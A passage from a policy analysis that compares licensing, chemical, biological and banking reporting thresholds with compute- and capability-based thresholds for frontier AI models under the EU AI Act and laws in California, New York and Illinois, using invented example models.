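The US Select Agent Program regulates who may hold certain viruses, bacteria and toxins. It mainly covered transfers between laboratories until Congress expanded it in 2002, after the anthrax letters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together.

The programme starts from a list that includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. The health and agriculture departments decide what to list by weighing how much harm an agent could do, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. They must review the list at least every two years. In 2021 the health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19, so an agent can be listed because researchers might make it, before it has caused an outbreak.

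Anyone holding a listed agent must first register. The laboratory names a responsible official, describes its work and security, and keeps an inventory. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Some experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval. Inspectors can also visit without warning, and *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites this power as a precedent for AI.

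If an agent is stolen or goes missing, the laboratory must tell the programme and law enforcement immediately and submit a form within seven days, even if the agent is soon found elsewhere in the laboratory. The laboratory must also immediately report any release that exposes a worker or occurs outside the primary containment, whether or not anyone falls ill.

The rules apply to toxins only when one investigator controls more than a set amount, such as 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1 gram of ricin. A supplier of smaller amounts must still check that the buyer has a legitimate need and report anything suspicious. Viruses and bacteria have no minimum, because a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample. A thief can likewise make any number of copies of an AI model's weights from one stolen copy, so a rule on theft should have no minimum either.

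Even a laboratory with a physical inventory can be wrong about what it holds. For about a decade, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax samples it believed it had killed with radiation. In 2015 a commercial laboratory grew live bacteria from one, and the Army eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories. Because tests had shown the samples were dead, nobody had treated them as a select agent, and no reporting duty arose. GAO looked for similar failures between 2003 and 2015 and found 21, while the programme had initially identified only ten.

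### Chemical stocks

The European rules on major industrial hazards are named after Seveso, an Italian town where an accident at a chemical plant spread dioxin in 1976. The current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, sets two threshold quantities for each category of dangerous substance and for some named substances. A site enters the lower tier when it reaches the first threshold and the upper tier when it reaches the second. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia.

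An operator in either tier must notify the authorities of what it holds and does on the site before operations start, and again before any significant increase or decrease in the quantities. It must also have a written policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also submit a safety report showing that it has identified the possible accidents and taken the necessary measures. It must review that report at least every five years and draw up an internal emergency plan. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

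The law counts the largest quantity that is present or likely to be present at any one time, so an operator can't escape by running the tanks down before an inspection. Nor can it stay below the limit by holding moderate amounts of several substances. Suppose a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. Each is below its own lower limit, but the operator has to add up the fractions:

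6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The total is at least 1, so the site enters the lower tier. The sum against the upper limits is 6/25 + 25/200, or about 0.37, so the heavier duties do not apply. The calculation covers the whole area under one operator's control, so spreading the stock over several tanks does not change the total.

Accident reports are separate from the stock notifications, which authorities use to see where an accident could happen. A member state must report an accident to the European Commission if, for example, it kills someone, or if a fire, explosion or leak involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity. Other countries can then learn from the accident. The member state should also report near misses of particular technical interest.

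The EU can change the quantities only through new legislation, while the Commission can update several of the more technical annexes by itself. Requiring legislation protects companies from sudden changes, but it is slow. An explosion of ammonium nitrate in Toulouse killed 31 people in September 2001. The EU adopted tighter limits for the substance in December 2003, and member states had until mid-2005 to apply them.

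### Cash and suspicion

US banks must file two kinds of report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. If a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, the bank must file a currency transaction report within 15 days, however innocent the transaction looks (some regular business customers are exempt). A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgment. The bank generally files one within 30 days if a transaction of at least $5,000 appears to involve criminal money, to have no lawful purpose, or to be intended to evade the reporting rules. The bank may not tell the customer about this report, and the law protects it from civil liability for filing.

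A customer can avoid the cash report by splitting a deposit across several days. If he deposits $27,000 in cash at once, the bank must file a report because the amount exceeds $10,000. If he deposits $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 at another branch that afternoon, the bank must add the two together and report the $18,000 if it knows they belong to the same person. But if he deposits $9,000 on each of three days, no day's total exceeds $10,000 and no cash report is due.

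Until 1986, US courts disagreed about whether breaking up a transaction to evade the report was illegal. Congress then made it a crime, known as structuring. The man with $27,000 is guilty of it even if he earned every dollar honestly. A café owner can legally deposit $9,000 every evening if that is what the till holds. A bank that notices the man's three deposits and suspects their purpose has to file a suspicious activity report, so an attempt to avoid the automatic report can lead to one based on the bank's judgment.

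However, purpose is hard to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, each for just under $10,000. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was a crime. Within months, Congress changed the law so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

The offence can also catch people whose money is legal. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which tax investigators had seized money for structuring. The source of the money was legal in 91% of the cases where the review could establish it. Congress has since limited such seizures by the tax authority to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime.

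In fiscal 2023 FinCEN received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. The volume is high partly because of inflation. When the Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972, that sum was worth about $75,000 in 2024 money and was unusual for a cash transaction, but the limit now covers ordinary ones such as the sale of a used car.

The usefulness of the reports is disputed. GAO found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked up only about one in twenty of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The banks have an interest in a low figure, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. Tax investigators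 point out that most of the people they recommend for prosecution already appear in a report. Both claims can be true, because a database may be valuable for looking up someone already under suspicion even if most of its entries are never read.

Critics of the suspicion-based system say that banks report defensively. A bank can face a heavy fine for missing a criminal but pays almost nothing for an unnecessary report, so it is safer to file when in doubt. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), by Előd Takáts, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, argues that as the fine for failing to report rises, banks report more and more weak cases, until the reports hardly help the government tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators took the milder step of clarifying that a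 transaction close to $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file.

Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so they would probably send dozens of notifications a year that a model had passed a threshold, and officials could read every one, as the NRC does. If developers faced fines for each suspicious user they failed to report, they could file millions of reports.

### What the limits have in common

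| | Nuclear licence | Select agents | Seveso | Cash reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the limit was chosen | From the safety analysis of the individual plant | By expert judgment of harm, spread and treatment | By the hazard of each substance | As a round sum, in 1972 |
| Who may change it | The operator applies, the NRC approves | The health and agriculture departments | EU legislators | The Treasury or Congress |
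| How the holder measures it | Instruments and regular equipment tests | Identification of the agent, and weight for toxins | Tonnes on site | Counting the cash |

These limits only roughly separate safe activity from dangerous activity. Eleven tonnes of chlorine, for example, are not much more dangerous than nine. The limits work because operators and regulators can usually tell whether one has been crossed, and because crossing it leads to a notification or a closer look, and only sometimes to a prohibition. A capability threshold can be similarly imprecise and still be useful.

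The analogy is weakest on measurement. A chemical site covered by Seveso can weigh its chlorine, and the result doesn't depend on who weighs it. A developer can only infer a model's capability from how it performs on tests, and the result depends on the tools and prompts that testers give it. Suppose the threshold for Alder, the invented model from earlier, is that novices using it complete half the steps of a laboratory task correctly. In February they complete 38%, and the developer files no report. In April a customer connects Alder to a search engine and a library of laboratory protocols, and novices now complete 61%. The model has crossed the threshold without being retrained.

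The nuclear rules are the most helpful, because whether a standby generator "works" is also an inference from tests. The plant must run those tests on a schedule, and missing one is itself a breach of the Technical Specifications. An AI rule could similarly require a new test whenever a developer adds a powerful tool or improves how it prompts the model, and treat a missed test as reportable. Seveso's phrase "likely to be present" suggests a second rule, under which developers would assess a model with the tools customers are likely to give it, as well as those it has on the day of the test. Neither rule would eliminate measurement error, and the Dugway case shows how long a false negative can last when everyone trusts the same test.

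Ortega proposes something close to a nuclear licence for AI. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim. For example, if the developer claimed that Alder could not help a non-expert attack a power grid, and someone was then using it to do so, the developer would have to report this without first deciding how much harm was likely. This approach suits AI because capability differs from model to model, much as safety analyses differ from one nuclear plant to another.

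It also lets developers write their own limits, and Ortega concedes that they would have an incentive to claim as little as possible. The suggested remedy is for a government agency to review the case before release and insist on certain broad claims. The NRC has that power over Technical Specifications, but it can judge them against decades of operating experience. An AI agency would have much less experience, so at first it would probably have to rely on a few standard claims that every developer must make.

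AI users can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts or several companies' models. Banks can add up a customer's deposits because they check identities, but an AI developer may know only a user's email address and cannot see what the user asked other companies' models. Developers can also stay under a threshold by testing a model without its best tools, or by stopping the tests just before they give a worrying result. An equivalent of the structuring offence would make it unlawful to arrange tests to avoid a notification. That purpose would be as hard to prove as it was with Ratzlaf, so the rule would need to require developers to record which tools and prompts they tried and why they stopped testing.

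## Choosing which models are covered

A coverage threshold is normally a set value of something measurable. US banking law, for example, puts banks with at least $250 billion in assets under closer supervision. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that any such threshold is imperfect, because most risks rise gradually and a law can only use measurable quantities. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and California's current AI law cites it.

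### Five possible tests

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start with a criterion that fits the purpose of the law. Head count or revenue may work if the aim is to spare start-ups paperwork, while a law against the misuse of a dangerous capability could use test results. They then consider how early a developer can know where a model stands on the criterion, how hard it is to measure, and whether anyone outside the company can check it. Outside checks matter because companies decided for themselves whether an earlier New York AI policy covered them, and few visibly complied.

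| Test | When the developer knows | Who else can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Data centre operators | Small but dangerous models |
| Revenue | After each financial year | Auditors and tax authorities | Rich laboratories with few sales |
| Number of users | After release | Hardly anyone, for open models | Models in internal use |
| Evaluated capability | Late in training or after it | Testers with access to the model | Abilities the tests fail to bring out |
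| Designation by an authority | When the authority decides | Anyone, if the decision is public | Models the authority has not heard of |

Revenue is a poor guide to who builds powerful models. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a very influential model, and in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had fairly few employees. A supermarket chain that is only trying out AI may be far larger. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against general measures of company size. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a size test specific to AI, such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power. This would exclude the supermarket chain and cover a laboratory that spends billions on AI but sells nothing, although outsiders would find research spending harder to check than revenue.

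The number of users indicates how many people a fault could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act places heavier duties on online platforms once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. For foundation models, the number is available only after people start using the model, and the developer of an open model may never learn it. A threshold based on user numbers would also miss a model like Alder, which could help novices plan virology work before anyone outside the company had used it.

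Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments worry about. But experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust, and developers get the results after they have made most of their decisions about the model. For example, a law can hardly require precautions with training data if the developer learns only after training that the law applies.

An authority can also designate models individually, which helps it cover unusual models that a formula would miss. But it needs staff who can spot these models, and companies can't easily plan for designations they can't predict. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a US federal executive order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models gives no compute figure and leaves even the general definition of covered models to the director of the National Security Agency.

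### Estimating training compute

Training compute became the standard test largely because a developer can work it out in advance. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter (one of the numbers it learns) takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

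training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model called Birch, also invented, with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Birch's training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, Birch would cross the EU's threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

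The hardware provides a second estimate. If the developer runs 10,000 chips at 40% of capacity, and each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, the chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, training Birch takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. A cloud company that rents out the chips could make a similar calculation from its own records.

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count toward its training compute. If Birch used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

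A rule also has to specify what counts toward a model's total training compute besides the main training run. The EU includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and the production of synthetic data (training material generated by a model). The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. The American state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but do not mention synthetic data. Companies acting in good faith could therefore calculate different totals for the same model.

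### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act applies to "providers", meaning anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of these models have duties such as keeping technical documentation, but the heavier duties, including incident reporting, apply only to models with "systemic risk".

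A model belongs in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to establish, the Act presumes a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Birch's developer knows the size of the run when it books the chips, so its notification should arrive around the start of training. If the developer had not foreseen crossing the threshold, the notification would be due by day 43, two weeks after the run passed 10^25 operations on about day 29 of 104.

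A provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. For instance, a company might have used a great deal of compute to train an experimental model that turned out far weaker than the leading models. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, it rejects the argument and the heavier duties apply.

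The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the results of capability tests and the model's reach. Reach counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. From six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

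The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This makes the threshold easier to update than the Seveso quantities for chemicals, which can only be changed through new legislation.

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise a company that ignored it. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

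Companies evidently had trouble with the rule. The AI Office published answers to questions from webinars and consultations, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says they cover how systemic risk relates to training compute. Outsiders can't easily judge how many providers have notified on time, because the notifications are not public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but a large model may be missing from it because the provider failed to notify or because it rebutted the presumption.

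Prompt notification gives officials time to prepare, but they can't tell from a compute figure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The Commission depends on the provider's later risk assessment for that. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

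### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on frontier models, and all use the same two thresholds. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Its developer is a "large frontier developer" if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions "materially identical".

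| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Register of large developers | None | Public, renewed every two years | Public, renewed every year |
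| Official advice on updating the law | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2029 |

Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, whatever its revenue. Only large developers, those that meet the revenue test, must also publish a safety framework and send summaries to the state of how they assess the risks of internal use. New York and Illinois divide the duties in the same way.

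Fewer developers face penalties for failing to report incidents than are required to report them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes a civil penalty for this failure only on large frontier developers. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state's Senate passed has the same limit. In either state, a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales would have to report an incident, but would not risk this penalty if it did not.

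The first version of New York's law would have treated that laboratory as a large developer. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended law uses California's revenue figure instead. Companies now have the convenience of one definition in both states, but New York replaced an AI-specific test with the kind of general size test that Bommasani and colleagues had advised against.

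Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that developers will stop short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid reaching $500 million in revenue. The revenue test counts affiliates, so a company can't avoid it by moving its AI team into a subsidiary. Staying under the compute threshold is easier, but it would usually leave a leading developer with a weaker model. Companies whose training runs would end close to the threshold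 anyway are probably the most tempted.

None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the state when a model passes 10^26 operations. California may first learn of a model from the report the developer publishes on release. The registers in New York and Illinois will list each large developer, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. Large developers' quarterly summaries on internal use could cover an unreleased model, but only if the company has assessed it. A state that wants to learn of powerful models during training would have to add a notification duty like the European one.

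Federal proposals use similar tests. A blueprint from the advocacy group ARI keeps the 10^26 threshold and covers only a few well-resourced developers. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would base developers' duties on their size.

### Why a fixed number ages

As companies train larger models, a fixed compute threshold covers more of them. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be unremarkable for their time, and an agency that planned to read every filing closely may no longer be able to.

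Developers need less compute over time to produce a given ability, so dangerous models can appear below a compute threshold. Suppose it takes 10^26 operations in 2026 to train a model that can help a novice plan virology work, and that amount falls by a factor of three each year. By 2028 it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is barely above the EU's threshold and far below California's.

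The threefold rate is only an illustration, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that training is becoming more efficient so quickly that lawmakers may have to update compute thresholds very often.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when somebody uses it. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and often do better the longer they reason. Running Birch takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^11 operations per token. A 500-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 operations, while an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 8 × 10^16, or 200 times as many. Birch may solve much harder problems with the longer reasoning, but its training compute stays the same.

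Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, causes a similar problem. If a company trained a 20-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of Birch's output, it would use 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 1/150 of what Birch needed, and the small model might gain much of Birch's skill. New York's original law had a separate test for distilled models, which applied once the compute cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. The amended definition has no such test.

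### Modified and open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it, for example so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Doing this to Birch with 10 million tokens of examples would take 2.4 × 10^19 operations by the usual formula, less than a millionth of what its original training took.

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Birch would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This threshold sensibly exempts a law firm that adapts Birch to its own documents, but it also exempts the person who removed the safeguards.

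California's law has much the same effect. It adds later fine-tuning to a model's total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to pass 10^26 operations, so a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not qualify. The Illinois Senate's text does not expressly require the person to have supplied all the compute. A court might therefore read it to include some developers who modify another developer's model, although that would be surprising, given how closely the text follows California's law.

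The original developer still has duties. In California, publishing the weights counts as deployment, so a developer must publish its report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the weights. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. Neither law can make a developer report what others do with copies it cannot see, and someone who used a computer worm like the Toronto researchers' in a real attack would have no reason to report it.

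A coverage test can do little to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards after release. It would be more useful to require the developer to assess the model before release, assuming someone will remove them, and to collect incident reports from victims and security companies as well as developers.

### A fixed number, an indexed number or a filter

Compute still has advantages as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues note that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, that developers can estimate it before building a model, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. The filter takes little effort to apply, and most companies can tell immediately that they are far below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only test, and that it may work best for identifying developers who deserve a closer look.

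A filter should be lower than a threshold that triggers the full set of duties, because nobody may examine a dangerous model that falls below the filter, whereas the developer of a harmless model above it only has to run some tests. A filter of 10^25 operations is therefore better than one of 10^26.

Every company can understand a fixed numerical threshold, but it will have to be revised regularly. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the California report, identifies three obstacles to revision: companies worry about sudden changes, others worry that an agency will extend its powers too far, and the agency may lack the expertise to choose a new figure. LawAI suggests regular reviews with set procedures and consistent timelines.

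An indexed threshold would change by a formula, but whether it should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the law. A law meant to keep track of the leading companies could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26, and Birch would no longer be covered, although it was as capable as before. If the law were meant to keep track of a dangerous ability, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, and the number of covered models would grow quickly.

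California's yearly review leans towards keeping coverage on the most advanced models. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend definitions that keep "frontier model" at the frontier of AI development. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them. In its SB 53 findings, however, the Legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

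With a compute filter followed by evaluation, a developer would notify the authority when it planned to exceed 10^25 operations, then run a short set of agreed tests. The results would determine its further duties, and the authority could also bring in a smaller model it was worried about. This approach costs more than a fixed compute threshold and relies on tests that are still immature, but it is the best choice for a government that wants to know about dangerous capabilities, because compute alone measures only how much computation went into a model. A government without enough technical staff could start with a fixed threshold and a power to designate exceptions, then add the tests as they become more reliable.

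## Setting capability and risk thresholds that can be measured

A compute filter identifies which models to test, but it does not specify what test result, or what level of risk, requires a developer to notify the government. A good threshold is clear enough that two competent people looking at the same evidence will agree on whether a model has reached it. Most of the thresholds that companies have published would not meet this standard.

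### Adding up the risk

To compare a model with a risk threshold, an assessor lists the ways the model could contribute to a disaster, estimates how much it raises the yearly probability of each, and multiplies that figure by the number of deaths. The sum of the products is the expected harm:

expected harm = (probability 1 × deaths 1) + (probability 2 × deaths 2) + …

For Alder, the invented model that helps novices plan virology work, the assessment might look like this:

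| Scenario | Added probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known toxin | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| A small group releases a known virus | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| A trained team creates a new pathogen | 1 in 100 million | 5 million | 0.05 |

The total is 0.08 deaths a year, just under the government's limit of 0.1. More than half of it comes from the least likely scenario, for which nobody has any data. If the true probability of a new pathogen were 1 in 50 million, the total would be 0.13 and Alder would be over the limit.

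A single total can also hide a scenario that would be unacceptable by itself, so regulators usually set several limits and allow a lower probability for events that kill more people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed such limits in other industries and found that they vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations treat even 1 in a billion as unacceptable. Alder's virus scenario, at 1 in 100,000, would be 10,000 times over the Swiss limit but would fall between the two British figures. In such a middle band, regulators typically require a company to keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

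The scope of the threshold matters as much as the number. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards in a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. A government that allowed 0.1 deaths for each of Alder's three scenarios would be allowing 0.3 in total. It also has to choose the period the threshold covers. Twelve months would fit a company's planning cycle, but a biological weapons project may take several years, and most of the harm would then fall outside the assessment.

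Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the risk that a model adds to a baseline, but it is unclear whether that baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each company can excuse a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds in principle. A government can hold cyberattacks and pathogens to the same standard if it measures the harm from both in deaths or money. A company that commits to a limit before testing will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Developers can still look for cheaper or better safeguards, as long as they stay under the limit.

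The risk estimates are the weak point. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model can also easily lower an uncertain probability estimate.

Critics also object that a foundation model, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict the threshold to single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company built a product on the model and could be held accountable. Another objection is that society will never agree on an acceptable number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model.

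They propose using a risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold. Suppose the government sets a limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year for one scenario, in which a novice releases a virus that kills 1,000 people. The added probability of an outbreak must then stay below 1 in 10,000 a year (0.1/1,000). If the intelligence services expect five novices a year to make a serious attempt, Alder may raise each one's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. Virologists then judge how well novices would have to do on a laboratory test before their chances rose that much, and set the capability threshold at completing half the steps.

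If the intelligence services expected 50 attempts, the allowance would shrink to 1 in 500,000 and the capability threshold would have to be lowered. If filters reliably stopped nine attempts in ten, the allowance would be ten times larger. The last step, estimating real-world success from a test score, relies almost entirely on expert judgment, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the capability threshold but not determine it mechanically. The exercise is still worth doing because it exposes hidden assumptions. They noted that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and seldom asked how likely that was.

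The EU has since adopted much the same order of priority. Its Code of Practice requires companies that sign to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and allows them to add risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, quotes the Code in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds.

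Anthropic has become less specific about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet give much detail in advance, and recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic's account of the science is probably honest, but a government can't easily attach a reporting duty to a threshold if the developer chooses the evidence afterwards.

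### Biological thresholds at three companies

Companies are easiest to compare on biological weapons because nearly all of them cover that domain. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that METR compared in December 2025.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | For the higher threshold, the best AI models of 2023 |
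| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a human | For the lower threshold, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None in METR's comparison | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar lower thresholds, but a model could plausibly reach one company's threshold and not another's. The companies don't define "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" with numbers. Google DeepMind's version is partly a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on both what the model can do and how many people would try to build a weapon.

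The fixed baselines are the best feature of these definitions. If a company compared each new model only with the previous one, capabilities could increase greatly over several models without any single increase counting as significant help. Comparing each model with the tools of 2021 measures the total increase. A legal threshold should name a baseline year for the same reason.

A company whose model reaches one of these thresholds may not have promised to tell a government. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, looked for such promises. Anthropic's was the clearest. It promised to notify a "relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protections beyond the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated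 and material risk to public safety. DeepMind might therefore not tell the authorities if it considered its own safeguards adequate. The institute found no promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic made its promise in a policy that it has since replaced. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of GovAI, explains that the February 2026 version no longer sets out escalating safety levels, so it is unclear what would now trigger the notification. In the July version, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon once a model reaches the higher biological threshold, and to share them with policymakers along with recommendations. Officials would find that useful, but they would also need to know which model had reached the threshold, and when.

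### Scores too close to call

Even a threshold with a number can be hard to apply. Suppose the government sets the threshold at 50% of a set of 100 laboratory tasks, and Alder completes 46. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance if the testers drew another 100 tasks of the same kind, is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Alder's true ability is probably within two standard errors of its score, or between about 36% and 56%. Neither the developer nor the government can show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

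A test would need about 600 tasks to distinguish 46% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence. Good laboratory tasks are expensive because specialists have to write and mark them, and very similar tasks add less information than this calculation assumes. If the test measures how well novices do with the model's help, differences between the novices increase the error further.

A rule can avoid this problem by specifying whether uncertain results require notification. It could require developers to notify unless the whole range lies below the threshold. They would then be exempt only if they scored about 40% or lower on a 100-task test, or 46% or lower on a 600-task test. A developer that scored 46% on the smaller test and objected to notifying could pay for a larger one.

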